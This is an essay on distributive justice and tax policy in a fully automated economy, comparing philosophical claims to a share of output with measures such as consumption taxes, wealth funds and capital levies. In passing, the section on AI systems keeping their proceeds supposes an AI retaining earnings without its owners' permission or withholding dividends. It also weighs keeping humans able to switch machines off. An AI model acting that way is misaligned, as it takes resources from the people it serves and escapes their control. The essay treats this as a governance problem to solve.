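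In Nozick's theory, owners are entitled to their property whether or not they are useful. A retired bus driver keeps her shares after buses start to drive themselves. But people who own nothing have no claim on anyone's shares except through Nozick's version of Locke's proviso, which forbids owners to leave others worse off than they would be if the resource had remained open to all.

Suppose each of the 90 could have got 0.2 a year by farming or gathering on unowned land. If the ten cover all the land with solar panels and robot farms, and the 90 have no other income, the ten owe them 0.2 each. That is 18 in total, or 1.8% of output. The claim is to a fixed amount, so it would still be 18 if output grew a hundredfold.

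The proviso can also limit the rights of someone who acquired land fairly. In Nozick's example, every water hole in a desert dries up except one. The owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought is not his fault. A farmer could be in the same position as that owner if machines took up all the land around her. But Nozick lets a researcher who makes a new drug from plentiful ingredients set any price, because nobody is worse off than if she had never made it. By the same reasoning, the ten could charge what they liked for machines, though not for the land and sunlight the machines use.

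Left-libertarians go further and hold that natural resources belong to everyone equally. In Widerquist's *Basic Income* (2013), Nicolaus Tideman and Peter Vallentyne defend a global rent that landholders would pay for what they hold. If the ten paid the full rent of 50 into a fund for all 100 people, each person would get 0.5. In the United States, 5% of national income is about $3,700 a year per person. But if scarce resources eventually absorb all income, as Trammell and Patel expect, the same rule would give everyone 10, an equal share of the whole economy. People would therefore be owed the most when land was scarcest and food most expensive.

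Allègre objects that an equal right to natural resources is a right to use them, not a right to the proceeds. Taken strictly, this would let the 90 farm nine-tenths of the land by hand while the machines used the rest. The 90 could eat, but everybody might be poorer than if the 90 could rent out their plots. Donselaar, in *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu*, also rejects the argument that a full-time surfer deserves compensation because others use his share of productive resources. The objection is strongest when the surfer has no use for the land himself, whereas a hungry person would have a use for it.

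Bauer asked Sen how far back anyone should go in correcting historical wrongs. Sen replied that this is a problem only for people who, like Bauer, want to justify inherited advantage. Nozick has the same problem, because few plots of land have a history free of conquest.

### A common inheritance

Thomas Paine based a claim to income on inheritance in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its natural state was everyone's common property, so a farmer owns the improvements he makes but owes the community rent for the land. Paine wanted a tax on estates to fund £15 for everyone at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He insisted that these payments were a right, not charity. Commonweal calls his scheme the first universal basic income.

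Paine added that people owe much of their other property to living in society. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, tried to estimate how much. After comparing the richest countries with the poorest, he doubted that "social capital", by which he meant mainly stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of organising and governing, produced less than about 90% of income in the rich ones. By his reasoning, if someone earns $70,000 in a rich country and would earn $7,000 in a poor one, the society around her accounts for the difference.

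In the example, the ten would owe 900, or 9 for each of the 100 people. Simon's practical proposal was milder: a flat tax of 70% on all incomes, half of which could pay for existing government programmes and half for an equal payment to every inhabitant. Each person in the example would receive 3.5. Simon estimated that the payment in the United States would have been about $8,000 a year when he wrote. The same fraction of American national income is now about $26,000 per person. Taxpayers would keep 30% of their income, which he pointed out was three times what they had earned by their own efforts.

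Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly reach a similar conclusion in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They draw on the economist Robert Solow, who attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change rather than to additional capital. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs describes inherited capital, technology and institutions as a gift to which every member of society has an equal right, regardless of how much they take part in full-time employment (quoted in BIEN's *Philippe van Parijs, “Basic Income And Social Democracy”*).

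This argument holds up better than the first two if work ends, because it never depended on the recipients doing anything. It may even grow stronger, since none of the machines' output would come from anyone's current work. But Sen's objection to Clark also applies to Simon. Removing social capital might cut a rich country's income by 90%, but removing all its workers would cut it by nearly 100%, at least before automation, so neither figure measures the share that social capital or workers produced.

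It also does not follow that everyone owns what nobody alive created. A robot maker who uses Pythagoras's theorem does not stop anyone else from using it. Simon's supporters could answer that they want a share of the income, not the knowledge, and that if nobody earned that income, the fairest way to divide it is equally. That seems reasonable, but this argument relies more on equality than on inheritance.

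If the argument from shared knowledge succeeds, it is hard to confine to one country. The knowledge behind a robot came from many countries, so people in a country without robots seem to have as good a claim as people living near the factory. Simon based his estimate on differences between nations but left aside the question of justice between them.

### Need and membership

People need food whether or not they have produced, bought or inherited anything. If a decent life costs 1 a year, the ten owe the 90 a total of 90, or 9% of output. Everyone who can afford to help owes this, not only firms that replaced workers. If output grew a hundredfold, need alone would not entitle the 90 to more, except where being poor relative to others creates new needs. For example, a phone becomes a need when nobody can find a home or see a doctor without one.

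John Rawls's theory of justice supports a larger claim. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. Suppose the state taxes the ten, divides the money equally among all 100 people, and finds that the ten build fewer machines when taxes are high:

| Tax rate | Output | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 2 |
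| 50% | 800 | 4 |
| 80% | 300 | 2.4 |

Under the principle, 50% is the best of these three rates because it gives the 90 the largest amount. The usual reason for tolerating inequality is that people need an incentive to work, but nobody in this economy works. If machines also made the investment decisions, and output stayed at 1,000 at any tax rate, the principle would require an equal share of 10 for everyone.

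But Rawls also thought of society as a system of cooperation, and he did not want to support people who would not do their part. In a footnote that *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) quotes, he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves without public funds. Van Parijs replied in a 1991 paper that the surfers should be fed.

The philosopher Stuart White turned Rawls's worry into what he calls the exploitation objection. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he describes it as the complaint that an unconditional income lets people live off their fellow citizens' labour without contributing anything in return. If the state taxes a nurse and gives the money to a surfer, she has worked some of her hours for him. Van Parijs had answered that good jobs are scarce assets, so those who hold them owe something to those who do not. White accepted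 this up to a point, but noted that a job, unlike a field, pays nothing unless somebody does the work.

When machines do all the work, no nurse works longer to support the surfer. The ten still lose money to him, but they cannot complain that he lives off their labour. According to Karl Widerquist's *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White accepted that the objection largely does not apply to taxes on natural resources and past accumulation, but thought these taxes could not fund an adequate payment. In the example, they could apply to the entire 1,000.

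Widerquist adds that a rule against feeding people who do not work is fair only if it applies to everyone, and property owners already escape it. In the example, the ten work no more than the 90.

A stricter form of the reciprocity objection might survive. Lister's *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* (2020) treats reciprocity as both a duty and a limit on what people owe one another. If others owe a fair share only to those who do their part, someone who does nothing can't complain about not getting one. But doing one's part can hardly require work that nobody wants done. Rawls made the same allowance in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), where he assumed that much work needed doing and that jobs were not scarce. Where both assumptions fail, being willing to help should count as doing one's part.

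Who is entitled to a share is harder to settle before automation is complete, while society still needs a few nurses and electricians. These workers can reasonably object to supporting people who refuse to take a turn at the work. *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, by Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, examines how people should share the benefits and burdens of work if technological unemployment becomes widespread. Taxing machines before taxing wages would meet part of the workers' objection, though they would still have less free time than everyone else.

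### Income without a say

Most of the arguments above concern the size of the payment. The 90 could receive 4 each and still have no influence over what the machines make, while the ten might spend the rest on hospitals, a palace, or more machines. Property gives control as well as income, but only to owners. Common inheritance could justify giving everyone a say, since people who jointly own a field normally decide together how to use it, but Simon asked only for money.

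Cordelli, a political philosopher, thinks it is wrong in itself for citizens to have no say over investment. Investment decisions determine which industries grow and which of many possible futures a society gets. Under capitalism, she argues, nobody chooses that future. Investors compete, imitate one another and guess what others expect, and the outcome is a "rule of none". She calls the result alienation, because citizens cannot understand their society as something they made together or affirm it as an expression of their priorities.

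To isolate the problem, she imagines handing the decisions to a computer that is trustworthy, transparent and responsive to reasons. She thinks that even if the computer chose well, something would be wrong, because people would have no part in making their own future. She also says that people would remain alienated in a capitalism without value-producing labour, if one could exist, and a larger basic income would not change that.

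Not everyone will share her intuition about the computer. One vote among 200 million hardly makes anyone the author of an investment plan, although the small deliberative bodies she favours might do better. She also puts overcoming alienation ahead of efficiency, even if capitalism did reduce poverty. That is hard to accept on behalf of people who are short of food, but easier in the example, where a decent life for all 100 people would take only a tenth of output. They could lose some output to inefficiency in exchange for a say and still live decently.

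Self-financing machines could also undermine Cordelli's view that nobody rules. She argues that owners don't always dominate other people, because a factory owner can keep producing only while investors value the factory, and no owner controls what investors think. But an owner whose mines, power stations and robot factories paid for their own expansion would not need outside investors. That owner would then be deciding what the economy was for, and the 90 could object to being under the owner's power even if their payments arrived on time.

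## Which arrangements could keep human claims in place?

A moral claim to a share of output helps nobody until an institution collects the share and pays it out. Which institution would work depends on how people are losing their claims. For instance, a monthly payment can make up for lost wages, but it does not stop an AI system that reinvests everything it earns from outgrowing all human owners.

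| What goes wrong | Arrangements that address it |
|---|---|
| People lose their wages | Taxes that fund a payment to everyone; steering technology towards tools for workers |
| A few people own most of the capital | Public wealth funds; shares for everyone; inheritance taxes |
| Owners who reinvest outgrow owners who spend | Minimum spending rules; taxes on the capital of AI systems |
| Machines or their owners bid up land and energy | Reserved land; guaranteed food and energy |
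| Owners evade the rules | Registers of machines; permits sold before machines exist; agreements between countries |

### Taxing what people spend

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, so automation would shrink that revenue just as more people needed support. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives a formula for the most a wage tax could raise. If people work 0.5% more for each 1% rise in take-home pay, the limit is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 9.5% when it is 10%, and 1% when it is 1%. American taxes now come to about 25% of GDP.

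In an economy a hundred times larger, 1% of output would equal all of today's output. A government that collected only that share could still pay for everything it does now, but it could not pay people an income that kept pace with the economy.

As long as people do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. Suppose a woman has $150 and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 50% tax on everything she buys, she can have $100 of goods now or $110 of goods next year. She still gains 10% by waiting, so the tax gives her no reason to save less. A 50% tax on investment income would cut the gain to 5%, and over 30 years her savings would grow about fourfold instead of seventeenfold.

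Today a consumption tax also discourages work, because it reduces what an hour's work can buy. That effect disappears when nobody works. Trammell and Patel therefore say that in an economy where capital alone drives growth, a flat consumption tax whose revenue is shared equally among everyone introduces no inefficiency.

The 50% tax takes a third of whatever an owner spends, now or later. Without wages, it is equivalent to a single levy of one-third on all existing capital, which the state collects gradually as owners consume. A government could keep raising the rate until everyone consumed nearly the same amount, while private owners went on making all the investment decisions. But Korinek and Lockwood expect evasion and untaxed production at home to limit how high the rate can go in practice. For example, an owner whose robots grew her food and built her house would buy little that the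 state could tax.

The tax also raises money only when owners spend. In the previous section's economy, ten people own everything and output is 1,000. If they reinvest 850 and spend 150 including the tax, the state collects 50, or 0.5 for each of the 100 people. If they reinvest everything, it collects nothing.

For the tax to last, voters have to hold the rate steady for generations. Owners will postpone spending if they expect a cut and spend sooner if they expect a rise. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax does not stop capital from concentrating, because large investors can earn higher returns. The people paying most of the tax would therefore become fewer and more powerful, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby for its repeal.

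### Taxing capital that can move

To keep ownership widely spread, Trammell and Patel favour a high and progressive tax on capital, though they accept that such a tax would slow growth much more than it does now. In an ordinary economy where capital receives 40% of income, cutting saving by a fifth eventually makes output about 14% lower than it would have been, but growth then returns to its old rate, which depends on technology. When machines make machines, lower saving slows growth for as long as the tax lasts. In the earlier one-good example, cutting reinvestment from 50% to 40% of output lowers growth from 10% a year to 6%. After 50 years, the economy that saved more is over six times larger, so a 10% share of it is worth more than a 50% share of the other.

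Owners can also move their capital abroad. They rarely need to ship machines, because they can let the old ones wear out and build new ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the second country, it will have twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at 100%. Trammell and Patel also point out that advanced chips lose about 30% of their value a year, which speeds up the shift. They add that robot factories could go to places without skilled workers, or eventually to the open ocean or space.

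A consumption tax is less exposed to relocation, since most people care more about where they live than about where their machines are. But a country whose machines belong to foreigners cannot tax what those owners spend in their own countries.

An agreement between countries could solve the problem, and there is some precedent for enforcing one. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks that hid American customers with a 30% tax on payments they received from the US, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven full of self-replicating machines might outgrow all other countries combined, whereas Switzerland could not have outgrown even the United States by holding out. The agreement would therefore have to begin before any country had gained that much from staying outside it.

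### Income from foreign-owned AI

Countries that import AI face a harder version of this problem. Wossnig simulates a country like Britain whose firms pay licence fees to foreign AI companies, and assumes that the part of the fees above the cost of the service comes to about 13% of national output. Firms deduct the fees from their taxable profits, so corporation tax barely touches them. In the long run, the simulation gives these results:

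| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last column matters more than the revenue. If the foreign owners keep the fees, they use them to buy up the country's companies, and its people lose property income as well as wages. The figures are illustrative, because the size of the fees is an assumption and foreign owners in the main version of the model can spend their income only on local assets. A 30% tax on outgoing fees is well above what tax treaties usually allow.

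Wossnig finds that the location of the servers hardly matters, because the levy falls on sales within the importing country. The foreign company can still route its fees through a low-tax country unless the law prevents it. To keep the levy, the importing country would have to resist pressure from the government of the AI owners' country, and the United States has already objected to similar taxes on digital services. In the United States, the owners are residents, so ordinary taxes on wealth and investment income can reach them.

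Several Americans proposed taxes on AI in 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use. Mallory McMorrow, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax to pay for retraining. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to tax data centres' energy use, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from AI models. All of these were still proposals when Wossnig listed them in June.

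Of these, the revenue levy is closest to the taxes that work in Wossnig's simulation. A fixed charge per token would be hard to set. Wossnig cites an estimate that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge that began at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which compares the main proposals, Jakub Growiec and his co-authors give a different reason to doubt token taxes. Companies can copy AI software onto any suitable computer, so software becomes abundant while computers and robots stay scarce. The owners of the hardware eventually receive nearly all income, so a tax on software collects almost nothing, while a tax on hardware would still raise revenue.

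Growiec and his co-authors also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Companies would pay before the machines were built, which would make evasion harder. The plan would work only if inspectors had access to every large factory and governments kept the cap even when raising it would speed up their economic growth.

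### When AI systems keep the proceeds

Growiec and his co-authors also consider AI systems that keep what they earn, with or without companies' permission. For a country's people, this has the same effect as foreign ownership, because the income goes outside the human population. Inequality among people might even fall, since the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to people. A government that judged its policies only by inequality among people could think they were working while people's share of the economy shrank towards zero.

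A consumption tax would fail here too, because the AI system consumes nothing that a government would recognise as consumption. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing its capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more wood now leaves less to grow. Suppose the system's capital starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year before tax. With continuous compounding, people receive these amounts:

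| Yearly tax on the capital | First year | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 109 |
| 4% | 4 | 80 |
| 8% | 8 | 22 |

In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals people's discount rate, regardless of how productive the AI is or what it wants. Economists often put that discount rate at about 4%. If people gain less from extra income once they are rich, they should take more while they are still poor. In one such example, with capital earning 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

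If the rate is constant, the payments grow as fast as the system's capital, so people keep a constant share of its output even though they own none of the capital. But that share depends on the state's power to collect from a taxpayer that may control most of the economy. Corporation tax is a useful starting point, as Korinek and Lockwood say, because governments already know how to tax legal entities that are not people. Companies, however, have human managers whom a court can fine or imprison, and a self-replicating system may not.

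### Public wealth funds

A government that owns shares receives part of the income from capital without having to tax it. Norway and Alaska have put oil money into funds that own shares. Norway's fund, by far the larger, invests only abroad. Norwegian governments aim to spend an average of about 3% of the fund each year, the real return they expect. This spending covers a fifth or more of the national budget, and Norwegians receive it as public services, not cash.

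Alaska's fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 per resident. The state withdraws about 5% a year and divides it between public services and a cash dividend, which was $1,000 per person in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. These payments are too small to show how people would live if a dividend were their only income.

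Neither spending rule aims to preserve the fund's share of the economy. Suppose a public fund owns 20 of a country's 100 units of capital, and all capital earns 10% a year. The fund pays out 3% of its value each year, while private owners spend only 1% of theirs. The fund then grows by 7% a year and private capital by 9%. The table compares this with three alternatives:

| Rule | First year's payout | Fund's share after 50 years | Payout in year 50 |
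|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays out 3% | 0.6 | 8% | 20 |
| Fund pays out 1% | 0.2 | 20% | 18 |
| Fund pays out 3% and receives a yearly levy of 0.4% on private capital | 0.6 | 20% | 44 |
| Fund pays out 3% and private owners must also spend 3% | 0.6 | 20% | 20 |

Without outside help, the fund keeps its share only if it pays out the same fraction that private owners spend, which here is 1%. For the first 55 years, citizens would then receive less each year than under the 3% rule. Few of the adults who voted for the lower payout would live to benefit from it. A small levy on private capital does better on both counts, but it brings back the problem of owners moving their capital abroad.

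US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public should own half of the large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, according to *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey that found wide support for the idea. Sanders has since introduced a bill that would create a fund of about $7 trillion. A payout of 3% would give each American about $600 a year, so the fund could replace wages only if the companies became many times more valuable.

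The plan resembles the single levy on existing capital in Korinek and Lockwood's theory. Such a levy does not discourage saving if nobody expected it and nobody expects another, but a government that has just taken half of one industry will find it hard to convince people that it won't impose another. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. Both governments invested the income from a natural resource in many other businesses, whereas the proposed fund would depend on a few companies in one industry.

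Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with stakes in AI companies would have a reason never to let them fail. It would also lose money whenever its own regulators restricted them. The companies might welcome these incentives. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits.

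Sanders's plan was still a proposal when Cameron wrote about it in October 2026, but the federal government under President Trump already owned part of the chip maker Intel. Cameron also notes that OpenAI and Amodei have published policy papers on handling AI's economic effects.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth they create. The proposal was not government policy. If Wossnig is right about where the profits will go, a British fund would need to own foreign AI companies as well as data centres in Britain.

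Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholding mainly as insurance. The shares pay most if AI replaces workers, when wages and the taxes on them are falling. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. A government can therefore buy the shares without knowing which will happen, but it has to buy them before the outcome is widely known.

Alaska's experience shows that a fund can survive while people's claim on it weakens. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature. The constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee anyone a payment.

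Universal basic capital would give each person a stake in the capital stock. Growiec and his co-authors argue that it works only if people cannot sell their stakes or buy other people's, since otherwise someone facing eviction might give up a lifetime's income for a few months' rent. The stakes grow with the capital stock, while a fixed basic income becomes a smaller part of the economy every year unless politicians keep raising it, and owners would lobby them not to. Politicians might also find it harder to take shares away from people than to let a benefit fall behind.

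### Rules on spending and ownership

Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for rich individuals, like the one for American foundations, so that nobody can outgrow the rest by saving nearly everything. They call it a "somewhat ham-fisted" 100% tax on saving above a certain level. In the last row of the fund table, which includes this rule, the public fund keeps its 20% share, but its payout in year 50 is no higher than without the rule. The rule protects people's relative claim by slowing the growth of the largest fortunes.

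Rich people could get around the law by counting research or other investments as spending. An AI system could do so even more easily by buying computers. For companies and AI systems, the law would have to count only payments to people as spending. It would also have to be the same everywhere, or the biggest savers would move.

Trammell and Patel would also consider a maximum spending rate, to stop people from using up assets that they and their descendants will always need. Making basic capital impossible to sell has the same purpose. A spending limit would seriously restrict the freedom of people who own little, and many of them would vote against it.

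Inheritance taxes may do less harm to growth than other taxes on capital. By one estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it changes their saving less. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But trusts, companies and AI systems do not die, so the government would need to tax their assets at regular intervals, as Britain does with many trusts every ten years.

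The law could also keep machines from owning anything. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose denying machines legal personhood and keeping a register that links every large AI agent and robot to a legal owner, who would pay any tax on what it produces. Companies that receive major public support would also give between 1% and 5% of their shares to a public fund. Nobody has tried the scheme, and its tax rate depends on working out how much of each product's value came from people, software and robots. Sen's objection to Clark implies that this question may have no answer when production requires all three.

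The simpler rule, that every machine must have a human or corporate owner, is close to present law. It keeps legal title with humans, but an AI manager could keep the surplus without title by never paying a dividend. Owners would also need a right to payment that they could enforce without the manager's cooperation. If Salib and Goldstein are right that property rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, a permanent ban on AI ownership would remove that reason, so the ban is safest while people can still switch the machines off.

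### Reserved land and guaranteed food

In 2018, Korinek listed policies for a future in which competition for land and other fixed factors endangers people. One is a regular subsistence income for everyone. The government would have to define it in goods, such as food and heating, because a fixed sum of money could stop covering them. In the earlier example, a power company's bid raised the yearly rent on the land that feeds one person from $200 to $20,000. A guaranteed income of $15,000 would have been generous before the bid but would not have bought enough food afterwards.

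A tax on land rent could help pay for this income. It does not slow growth, because the amount of land is fixed and nobody can move it abroad. The tax can never raise more than the total rent, which is a small share of income today, but the same conditions that made food expensive would also raise rents.

Korinek's other proposal is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights. For example, each person might receive an acre of farmland that they could not sell. If the law also forbade them to lease it to power companies, food would stay cheap, but society would give up electricity worth up to $20,000 a year per acre. If the law allowed leases, the rent each person received would rise with the price of land, so they could still afford to eat as long as somebody grew food. The ban on selling matters more than the ban on leasing, since a sale can permanently end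 a family's claim.

Both versions require a legislature to keep refusing ever larger offers for the land. The history of reservations in the United States is discouraging. The government reserved land for Native American tribes by treaty, but settlers wanted it and most Native Americans could not vote. In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided much of the reserved land into private plots and opened the rest to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres.

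### Steering technology

A government could try to keep wages high instead of replacing them after they are lost. Korinek and Stiglitz, as summarised by Korinek and Lockwood, think a tax on technology that replaces workers could push companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. A fairer initial distribution of wages may be worth some lost output when taxes and benefits are costly or politically difficult.

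Trammell and Patel reply that steering cannot work permanently. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a constant share of it, wages must rise without limit. If a machine that fully replaces a worker can be built at some price, wages will eventually exceed that price.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, and a machine that could do her job costs $100,000 a year. If wages rise by 2% a year, the machine becomes worth buying after 35 years. A tax that doubles the machine's cost delays this by another 35 years. But if the machine also gets 10% cheaper every year, it becomes worth buying in five and a half years, and the same tax delays this by only another five and a half years. To hold off automation permanently, the government would have to keep raising the tax, and domestic companies and rival countries would gain more each year from ignoring it.

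Korinek and Lockwood agree that steering stops working once human work has lost most of its value. They would then direct research towards making food, housing and other necessities cheaper, which would let people buy more without raising their share.

Even a delay could be valuable, because people who still earn wages can buy shares, pay into a public fund and strike if a government breaks its promises. A new generation could build up savings in thirty-five years, but five and a half years is barely longer than one term of a parliament.
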